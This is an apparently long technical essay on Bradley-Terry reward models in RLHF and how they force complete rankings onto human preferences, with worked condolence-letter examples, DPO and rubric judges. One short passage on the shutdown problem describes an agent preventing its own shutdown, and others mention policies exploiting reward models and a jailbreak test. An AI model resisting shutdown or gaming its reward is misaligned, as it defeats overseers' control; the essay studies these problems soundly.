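# Bradley-Terry reward models and the assumption of complete preferences

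## Complete preferences, preference gaps and training on comparisons

A Bradley-Terry reward model turns human comparisons into scores. People see two outputs from an AI system, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the one they like better. Fitting the model to many such choices gives each output a score, with higher scores for the outputs people tend to pick. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying formula in 1952. Developers now use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method made famous by ChatGPT, in which they train a language model to produce outputs with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one stage of a longer training process, used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

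Scores rank every pair of outputs, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. People don't always rank every pair. Someone may read two answers, find neither better, and still refuse to call them equal. If training scores every output, can the trained system still have pairs that it does not rank? Training could introduce a ranking at several points. Labellers may have to rank two outputs even when they have no ranking of them, the reward model may rank pairs that the labellers did not, and optimisation may or may not carry these rankings over to the system.

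### Completeness and the small-improvement test

Decision theorists write $x \succsim y$ for "x is at least as preferred as y". An agent's preferences are complete when, for any two options, $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$ or both. They are transitive when $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$ imply $x \succsim z$. Economists often define rationality as completeness plus transitivity, as Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*.

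If $x \succsim y$ holds and $y \succsim x$ does not, the agent prefers $x$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, meaning the two options tie exactly. If neither holds, the agent has a preference gap. An agent's preferences are complete if they have no gaps.

People use the same words for indifference and for a preference gap ("I don't mind", "either is fine"), so it takes a test to tell them apart. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died. Letter A is warm and a page long, with one clumsy phrase. Letter A+ is the same letter with the phrase fixed. Letter B is short and restrained. A reader prefers A+ to A without hesitation, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B.

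This reader cannot be indifferent between A and B. Indifference would mean $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim A$. Since the reader prefers A+ to A, transitivity would then give $A^+ \succsim B$. It would also rule out $B \succsim A^+$, which together with $A \succsim B$ would imply $A \succsim A^+$, contradicting the preference for A+ over A. An indifferent reader would therefore prefer A+ to B, and the same holds for any other improvement to A. Repairing the phrase did not make this reader prefer A+ to B, so the reader has a preference gap between A and B. The reader might well still prefer a much better warm letter to B.

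The small-improvement test is older than its present name. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) illustrates it with lemon sorbet, apple pie and apple pie with whipped cream. Chang finds earlier versions in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, which uses it to distinguish preference from indifference, and in a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa. Chang also cautions that the improvement must be large enough to notice. A reader who overlooks the repaired phrase will answer "no preference" for A+ and B, just as for A and B, and the answers will look like a preference gap. In the letters example, the reader's clear preference for A+ over A rules out such an oversight.

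Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, build the test into their definitions. They start from strict preference alone and treat a person as indifferent between two options only if everything preferred to the first is also preferred to the second, and vice versa. The reader prefers A+ to A but not to B, so A and B fail the condition. This definition is useful to anyone working with labels because they can apply it using only whether people expressed a strict preference, without interpreting "about the same".

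### The theorem that assumes completeness, and Aumann's doubt

Completeness owes much of its standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles that yield outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose also that they are continuous (roughly, small changes in the probabilities never make a strict preference jump) and that they satisfy independence (mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves their order alone). Then some function $u$ gives each outcome a number such that, for any lotteries $p$ and $q$,

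$$p \succsim q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

No proof of the equivalence can drop the completeness assumption. The two sums are numbers, so one is always at least as large as the other, and if the equivalence holds, the agent ranks every pair.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that preferences are complete but did not argue for it. They asked the reader to accept "for the moment" an individual whose preferences are all-embracing, in a passage quoted in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017). Elsewhere they conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither say which option they prefer nor call the options equally desirable.

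In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that RLHF relies on the theorem to justify fitting a single reward, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for the people who supply the labels. Their preferences drift, depend on framing and can be intransitive. These preferences also have many dimensions, which the reward reduces to one number. Gaps are a separate failure, because the reader of the condolence letters can have one even if their preferences are perfectly stable and transitive.

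The economist Robert Aumann made the classic argument against the completeness axiom. He thought the other axioms failed only as descriptions of people, but he found completeness "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint" (quoted by Karni and Vierø). In his example, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble that gives coffee three times in four and tea otherwise, but prefers the gamble when the odds are reversed. The person declines to name the exact odds that would make the two equally good, and Aumann saw no reason why rationality should require them to.

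Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. It still has a utility function. If the agent prefers x to y, x gets the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. In the example of the letters, a score can put B above A+, below A, or between the two and still respect everything the reader prefers. Each of these scores also ranks B against A+ and A, which the reader never did. Later theorists keep the whole set of such functions and count only the rankings on which all of them agree. Much of the trouble with reward models comes from using a single such function and taking a higher score to imply a preference.

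To study how common preference gaps are, Nielsen and Rigotti asked more than 1,300 people online to compare gambles whose payoff depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Subjects could state a preference, report indifference, or skip the question if they did not know. The experimenters used each subject's answers to predict their choice in a question they never faced, and paid them according to that prediction. A careless answer could therefore cost them money, while skipped questions were left out of the estimate. In the main sample, 39 per cent skipped at least one comparison, though skips made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76 per cent skipped at least once. Letters to the bereaved are surely harder to compare than small sums of money, but these figures don't show how often people would be unable to compare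 them.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When one group was asked to choose, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. A second group was asked to supply a missing figure that would make the two plans equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke interpret this as incompleteness, because they count something as a preference only if it stays the same under irrelevant changes in the question. One can keep completeness by treating each way of asking as its own kind of preference, as they say some experimental psychologists do, but then a ranking obtained by one method is weak evidence about the ranking another would give.

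### Incomparability, parity or ignorance

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret cases like the three letters. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz regards them as cases of incomparability, in which no relation of better, worse or equal holds between the options and there is nothing further to say about how they compare. In Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells, a person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career is better, and a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one.

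Chang accepts the test but rejects that conclusion. On Chang's view the options are on a par, a fourth way for two things to compare. Unlike equally good options, options on a par differ in value, but the difference favours neither. One argument for this uses a chain of restrained letters that get gradually worse, from B down to one that gets the dead man's name wrong. Letter A is clearly better than the last letter, so the two are comparable. If a small change along one dimension cannot make two very different things incomparable, then A is comparable with every letter in the chain, including B. The argument depends on that premise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who have attacked it. Chang's second argument is that people do choose rationally between careers or places to live, and it is unclear how they could if the options did not compare at all.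 Raz replies that a choice can be rational as long as one has a reason for it and the alternative isn't better.

One letter may also be better without the labeller knowing which. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain every case, since people have authority over some of these comparisons. Whether the sorbet tastes better to you than the pie is not a fact hidden from you. Nielsen and Rigotti's results offer some support. Among subjects who said they were certain of the odds, 36 per cent still skipped a comparison, against 43 per cent of those who were unsure, so ignorance of the facts explains little of the skipping, though the subjects who were certain of the odds may still have been unsure of their own attitude to risk. Whether ignorance could explain a labeller's difficulty with the letters depends largely on the question. Labellers have authority over "Which do you like better?",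 as they do over the taste of the sorbet, but "Which will comfort this colleague more?" may well have an answer they don't know. John Broome, among others, defends a related view, that "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is for some heads.

The dispute affects how to interpret a reward model's ranking of A and B. If ignorance is the right diagnosis, there is a true order, and more labels from better-informed people could help estimate it. On the other two readings, there is no true order, so any order the model produces is an artifact.

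### Why anyone would want an AI system to have gaps

The best-known reason comes from the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as the problem of designing agents that people can safely shut down, that neither prevent nor force the shutdown, and that do useful work until then. Elliott Thornley proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent acts on its preferences between the results of pressing and not pressing the shutdown button. It follows, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), that an agent that expects to do more good while running will prevent its own shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. These gaps are between outcomes in the world, whereas a reward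 model scores text outputs.

Researchers disagree about whether preference gaps leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent with the reader's preferences might swap A+ for B, since it prefers neither, then swap B for A for the same reason, and end up with a letter it likes less than the one it started with. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that gaps lead agents into this kind of loss. Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with gaps can avoid it by looking ahead and never adopting a plan when it prefers another available one. Such an agent may keep A+ or swap it for B, but it won't then swap B for A.

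### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF normally starts from a language model that already follows instructions. The sequence Lambert describes then has four steps.

1. The developer takes a large set of prompts and samples two or more outputs for each. For the condolence prompt the samples might be A, A+ and B.
2. People compare the outputs. Some labelling interfaces offer a middle option for a tie; the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had none, so labellers had to lean one way. In practice most developers reduce the answers to a chosen output and a rejected one.
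3. The developer fits a reward model to these pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that yields one number for a prompt and an output together. Fitting raises the score of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn a difference in scores into a probability of being the one people pick.
4. The developer trains the language model against those scores. At this point people call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt.

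In the fourth step the policy $\pi$ does not simply chase the highest score. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y$, the training looks for the policy that does best on

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before preference training. It is zero when nothing has changed. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves less room to increase the score. Without a constraint like this, the policy tends to learn outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on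 the comparisons.

In the third step, the reward model cannot represent the reader's gap. To reproduce the reader's answers, it would have to give B the same score as both A and A+ while scoring A+ higher than A, which is impossible. It still has to give B a score. But the policy from the fourth step is a set of probabilities for writing one letter or another, and the penalty keeps those probabilities near those of a model that was not trained on the scores. Inferring a preference in the policy from a ranking in the reward model therefore requires a further argument.

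## How a Bradley-Terry model ranks every pair of outputs

The formula behind Bradley-Terry models is older than its name. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed it to rate chess players, in work that *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) dates to 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In Zermelo's setting each player $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and

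$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If someone's choices obey the axiom, there are strengths like Zermelo's that reproduce all the choice probabilities.

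In a reward model the players are outputs, and a match is a labeller's choice between two of them. Developers work with the logarithm of the strength, $r = \log p$, which can be any real number. This is the score. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y$ and $y'$,

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. These chances depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

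To train the model, the developer takes each comparison, with its chosen output $y_c$ and rejected output $y_r$, and charges the model

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss for each comparison is 0.11 if the model gave the labeller's choice a 90 per cent chance, 0.69 if it gave 50 per cent and 2.30 if it gave 10 per cent. Minimising the average loss over the dataset finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

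### One number per output

Because each score is a real number, the model's ranking of outputs is transitive as well as complete: if $r(y) \ge r(y')$ and $r(y') \ge r(y'')$, then $r(y) \ge r(y'')$. Even a reward model with random weights has a complete and transitive ranking of every text it can score. Training on labels can change the ranking, but it can't make it incomplete or intransitive. The model can represent indifference as an exact tie, but it can't represent a preference gap.

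The ranking also covers pairs that nobody compared, which in practice are nearly all pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where people had compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each output appears in a single comparison, so there are only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ outputs. Estimating a separate score for each output from random pairings would take on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. The reward model avoids this by computing the score from features of the text, so it can score outputs that no labeller has seen. It has to do this during policy training, because the policy keeps writing new outputs.

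Leaving some pairs uncompared is normal in the older uses of the model too. Statisticians require only that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Otherwise the best-fitting scores grow without limit. Hamilton and colleagues quote a 1983 argument that this kind of model gives the "one and only one correct way" to compare teams in an unfinished tournament, and remark that it "seems a little bold". The idea is at least natural for teams, since two teams that haven't met could still play, but two letters that nobody compared may be a pair that nobody could have ranked.

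The Bradley-Terry model makes three assumptions about human preferences that people often conflate. It assumes that preferences are complete, meaning every pair has a ranking, that they are transitive, and that the difference between two outputs' scores determines how often people choose each one, through the curve $\sigma$. None of these assumptions guarantees the other two. The Thurstone-Mosteller model replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, but its ranking is still complete and transitive. Someone who prefers one letter to another only if it is both warmer and shorter has transitive preferences but doesn't rank many of the pairs. Someone can also have a preference about every pair but prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and there is a large literature on such preference cycles.

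Most published criticism concerns transitivity or the curve. Sun and colleagues review two well-known objections from 2023, neither of which is about completeness. Rémi Munos and colleagues pointed out that the model cannot capture non-transitive preferences, and Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that methods built on it can overfit when labellers always agree.

### Fitting the three letters

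Suppose labellers compare each pair of the condolence letters the same number of times. They choose A+, the warm letter with its clumsy phrase repaired, over the original letter, A, in 90 per cent of comparisons. They split evenly between A and the restrained letter B, and again between A+ and B.

No scores reproduce these choices, because B would again need the same score as both A and A+. The same is true if we replace $\sigma$ with another curve, such as the one Thurstone and Mosteller used, as long as equal scores give even odds and a higher score gives better odds.

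The best fit is a compromise. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the scores of A+, B and A. The loss for the pair A+ and A, averaged over its comparisons, is

$$-0.9\log\sigma(a-c) \;-\; 0.1\log\sigma(c-a),$$

and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $\sigma(a-c) - 0.9$, the predicted share of wins minus the actual share. The other pairs work in the same way. Setting the total derivative for each letter to zero gives

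$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma(a-c) + \sigma(a-b) &= 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 && \text{(A+)}\\
\sigma(b-a) + \sigma(b-c) &= 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 && \text{(B)}\\
\sigma(c-a) + \sigma(c-b) &= 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 && \text{(A)}
\end{aligned}$$

At the best fit, then, each letter's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, even if no single pair comes out right. Since only differences matter, set $b = 0$. The equation for B becomes $\sigma(-a) + \sigma(-c) = 1$, which holds only if $c = -a$. The equation for A+ is now $\sigma(2a) + \sigma(a) = 1.4$. Substituting $t = e^a$ turns it into

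$$3t^3 - 2t^2 - 2t - 7 = 0,$$

whose one positive root is $t \approx 1.779$, so $a \approx 0.58$. The scores are about +0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A.

From these scores, the model predicts mild preferences on the two pairs where the labellers split evenly. It predicts that people will choose A+ over B 64 per cent of the time, and B over A equally often. It also underestimates the one clear preference in the labels, predicting that people will choose A+ over A 76 per cent of the time, when the labellers did so 90 per cent of the time.

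Nobody can tell from the model's scores alone that this has happened. If the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the best-fitting scores depend only on each letter's total wins, a property that Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1963 paper by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber. A different group of labellers might choose A+ over B 64 per cent of the time, B over A 64 per cent of the time and A+ over A 76 per cent of the time. Their totals are also 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, so they produce the same scores, even though this group, unlike the first, leans towards A+ over B.

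B's position also depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect. In the table, only the number of comparisons of each pair used in the fit changes, while the labellers' habits stay the same.

| Comparisons collected | A+ over A | A+ over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What labellers choose* | *90%* | *50%* | *50%* |
| Equal numbers of all three pairs | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Ten times as many of A and B as of each other pair | 71% | 69% | 52% |
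| None of A+ and B | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| None of A and B | 90% | 50% | 90% |

If nobody compares A+ with B, the model gives B the same score as A and predicts that A+ will beat it nine times in ten. If nobody compares A with B, the model moves B up level with A+ and predicts that B will beat A nine times in ten. In both cases the fit to the collected labels is perfect, so a developer who checked the model against them would find nothing wrong. (In a real reward model, similarities between the texts would also affect the scores. Here each letter's score is free.)

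### What the scores measure when labels break the model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls a Bradley-Terry model correctly specified when some set of scores reproduces the true choice frequencies. No set of scores does so for the letters, but two results show what the scores still measure.

The earlier result, from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), is that if the developer samples pairs uniformly and has unlimited data, the model orders outputs by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. For the letters, these averages are 70 per cent for A+, 50 per cent for B and 30 per cent for A. The ordering follows from the equations above. Each output's predicted wins must match its actual wins, and an output with a higher score has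 a better predicted chance against every rival, so an output with more wins must have a higher score.

A letter's Borda count depends on which other letters it is compared with. Suppose we add two rambling letters, and labellers choose B over each of them 90 per cent of the time but choose A or A+ over each only 60 per cent of the time. B's average is now 70 per cent and A+'s is 65 per cent, so the model ranks B above A+, even though labellers still split evenly between the two.

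Siththaranjan and colleagues were mainly interested in what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeller was. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of them prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the model learns to score those answers higher, even though the information would help poorer students a great deal and harm the others very little. They also proved that no method can always correctly rank outputs by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

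One experiment used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, to test reward models trained on a public dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. These models were small by today's standards, but the experiment shows that training on both sets of labels combined two conflicting standards into one ranking that neither group of labellers had given.

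Borda count is an exact description only for uniform sampling. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, dropped that condition. They proved that, apart from a constant, the training loss is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{labellers' choice frequencies} \,\|\, \text{model's predicted frequencies}\big)\Big],$$

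where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same measure of distance between probabilities that appears in the KL penalty. Training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the labels, and each pair counts in proportion to how often people compared it. That weighting explains the third row of the table, where the many comparisons of A and B pull those two scores almost level. A pair that nobody compared has no weight at all. The theorem guarantees nothing about such a pair, and the model ranks it anyway. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws a similar moral for labels pooled from many people: the score summarises a rule for combining their answers, and the rule depends on the sampling and the loss as well as on the people.

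Pukdee and colleagues also showed that one sufficient condition for the model to fit exactly is that, for a given prompt, the winning and losing outputs come from two independent sources. For example, a developer can take the winner from a strong language model and the loser from a weak one. The fitted score of a letter is then the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. The Bradley-Terry model fits such data perfectly even though no reader has compared the outputs, so a good fit is poor evidence that anyone's preferences over them are complete.

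### If only the order matters

A developer might reply that nobody needs the percentages. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, make this case in the conference version of their paper. What a developer wants from a reward model, they argue, is to identify the better output. It is enough that the learned score $\hat r$ puts outputs in the same order as the true reward $r$:

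$$\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big)\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) > 0 \quad \text{for any two distinct outputs.}$$

They call this order consistency. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has it. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to aim for it. They propose a simpler way, which is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an output won its comparison, without reference to its opponent, and use the classifier's raw output as the score. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets, and found the classifier a workable alternative.

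This removes the assumption about the curve $\sigma$ and leaves completeness where it was. The definition of order consistency refers to a true reward $r$ for every output. The earlier version of the paper states the assumption outright, as the existence of a fixed "oracle" utility value for each response. It also assumes that labellers find two outputs harder to tell apart the closer their true values are. Under that assumption an even split means that the values are nearly equal. Applied to the letters, it would make A nearly equal to B and B nearly equal to A+, which leaves the nine-to-one preference for A+ over A unexplained. (An even split can have other causes, including labellers who disagree and labellers who toss a coin.)

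If there is no true order between A and B, a score cannot get that order right or wrong. A weaker requirement is that the score agree with the true order only where there is one. Aumann's utility functions, in which a higher number need not mean a preference, meet this requirement. But such a score does not show which differences reflect a preference and which are an accident of fitting, and a training algorithm uses them all in the same way.

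The argument from order also has limited scope. If a developer samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order matters. If the developer instead trains a policy with a KL penalty, the sizes of the differences between scores matter too, because they determine how far the policy should shift its probabilities.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It might look like a way to avoid giving each output a number. It isn't, and the derivation shows why. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set it out starting from the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy for a given reward $r$ is

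$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The next step, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes, is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss contains only a difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains involves the policy $\pi$ that the developer is training and no separate reward:

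$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the score

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Researchers call it the implicit reward. Every output to which both models give nonzero probability has a single real number as its implicit reward, so these rewards rank every pair, including pairs that were never compared. If the policy could give the letters any probabilities, DPO on the 90/50/50 data would produce the same differences from B as before, +0.58 and −0.58. With $\beta = 1$, training would then multiply the odds of writing A+ rather than B by 1.78.

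The implicit reward measures how much training has raised or lowered an output's probability, not how probable the output is. If the reference policy wrote B ten times as often as A+, the trained policy would still write B more often, even though A+ has the higher implicit reward. Whether either ordering is a preference held by the policy is a separate question about what optimisation does with scores.

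### What developers use now

Bradley-Terry reward models remain common. Lambert wrote in November 2026 that they account for most preference tuning, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the pairwise loss as part of the standard recipe. But several recent technical reports describe a move away from them.

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and much of programming, developers use verifiable rewards, where a program tests the answer and returns a reward without any human comparison. For other tasks, some developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model and had the policy itself judge outputs against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. NVIDIA used a generative judge for *Nemotron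 3 Nano* (2025), arguing that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for the policy to exploit.

Lambert is less convinced and reports that generative models tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on benchmarks. Size may explain part of the disagreement, since NVIDIA's judge has 235 billion parameters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models with a single numerical output did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion, whereas generative models improved a lot between 7 and 32 billion.

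Other developers combine methods. *GLM-4.5* (2025) used fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model in training. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), mixes rules, trained models that score a finished answer, and generative judges. Its developers found that the trained models were efficient but easier to exploit, while the judges were more robust but noisier. These reports all come from organisations that publish their methods, so they are weak evidence about laboratories that don't.

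For completeness, what matters is the form in which the reward reaches the policy, and in these systems that is usually still one number per output. A rubric shows how this happens. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) a judge decides whether an output meets each criterion $k$, recording $a_k = 1$ if it does and $0$ if not, and the score is the weighted average

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

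A rubric for condolence letters might check whether each letter is warm, restrained and free of clumsy phrases. Letter A is only warm, A+ is warm and free of clumsy phrases, and B is restrained and free of clumsy phrases. With equal weights, A scores 1/3, and A+ and B tie at 2/3. If warmth counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, B falls below both A and A+. Somebody has to choose the weights, and every choice ranks B against A and A+. The separate verdicts contain more information than their average, and a developer could in principle train on them without adding them up.

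Aggregating a pairwise judge's results also ranks every pair of outputs. The judge for Nemotron 3 Nano reads two outputs together and gives each a helpfulness score, along with a score for their ranking. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a judge of this kind to compare every pair of outputs sampled for a prompt, then aggregated the results into rewards. The judge could favour neither output when comparing A with B or A+ with B, and still favour A+ over A. Averaging each output's results would then put B between A and A+, as the Bradley-Terry fit did.

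Some rewards take only two values. *AgentOmnia* (2026), an account of training AI agents, describes converting both rule-based and rubric-based rewards to 0 or 1. Such a reward produces many exact ties, but these cannot represent the preference gaps between B and the other two letters. If A+ earns 1 and A earns 0, B must tie with one of them and either beat A or lose to A+. B can tie with both only if all three letters earn the same reward, which discards the preference for A+ over A.

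Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, a generative judge can write that it is unable to rank two outputs, but the training algorithm still needs a number. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how Shopee, the online retailer, used a judge to train its CompassMax-V3 model. When a reference answer was available, an output earned 1 if the judge found it at least as good as the reference, and 0 if the judge found it worse. If B were the reference and the judge could not rank A+ against it, this rule would not cover the result, and the developer would have to decide whether A+ earns 1 or 0.

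## Forced choices and abstentions in preference data

A labeller may share the preferences of the reader of the condolence letters, who has no ranking of A and B or of A+ and B, but still have to rank both pairs. The labelling form limits the possible answers, the instructions explain when to give each one, and developers clean the results before training on them. Any of these can turn a preference gap into a preference or a tie before anyone fits a reward model.

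### What labellers may answer

An early and influential format for collecting preferences let people decline to make a comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They recorded each comparison as a pair of weights. The clip a contractor chose got a weight of 1 and the other got 0. If the contractor called the clips equally good, each got one half. If the contractor could not compare them, the researchers left the pair out of the database.

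Both extra buttons had narrow meanings. Contractors were to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. On the Atari games, they also had to use "can't tell" as little as possible. For a simulated pendulum, they were told to expect many "can't tells" because the pendulum would often be off the screen, so information would be missing. Someone who has read both letters carefully isn't missing information, and the letters don't look about the same. "Hard to evaluate" might loosely cover a preference gap, but neither button describes one well.

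Some of the instructions also settled trade-offs in advance. Contractors comparing clips of a one-legged hopping robot were to judge movement to the right first, and consider height only if the two robots were roughly equal on that. A contractor with such a rule can rank nearly any two clips, even if they would have had no preference of their own.

Later datasets often leave out the option to decline to choose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 labellers. A labeller can call either response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid if they are very bad. Labellers can't record a tie, and those who consider two responses tied "should slightly prefer the shorter one".

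Under this rule, a labeller with the reader's preferences picks B over A and B over A+ every time, because B is shorter, and picks A+ over A because it is better. The labels now rank B first, A+ second and A last, without any contradiction for a Bradley-Terry model to struggle with. B owes its place entirely to a tie-break about length. (The labeller might protest that the letters are not tied, but the form has no better answer.)

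Cleaning the labels can have a similar effect. Three to five people label each pair, and the developers keep the three labels that agree most, average them and round to the nearest whole number. Suppose the labellers have no ranking of a pair, and each tosses a coin to decide which response to call "slightly better". With five labellers, at least three tosses must match, so the three labels kept always agree and the pair enters training as a slight preference. With three labellers, all three labels agree a quarter of the time. Otherwise the average rounds to zero, and the developers leave the pair out of reward-model training. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between labellers and attribute part of it to the filtering.

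The answers depend on more than the form. Two firms supplied the labellers for this dataset, and one firm's labellers gave many more strong preferences than the other's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firm may have trained its people to judge more decisively, though the prompts also differed between the firms. The prompt for the generative judge they trained on this data also requires a strict ranking, even if both responses get the same helpfulness score.

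Some forms from 2026 are more permissive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let the people who checked its results choose either response, "tie", or "both bad / cannot judge". But neither form has an option for "both are good and I can't rank them". The reader would have to call two very different letters the same or file two good letters under "both bad / cannot judge".

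### Training people to fit the model

Instructions can change preference labels without changing people's values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026) with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short routes. They could judge a route by the points it collected or by its regret, meaning how far its moves fell short of the best available ones. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can do well on points but badly on regret.

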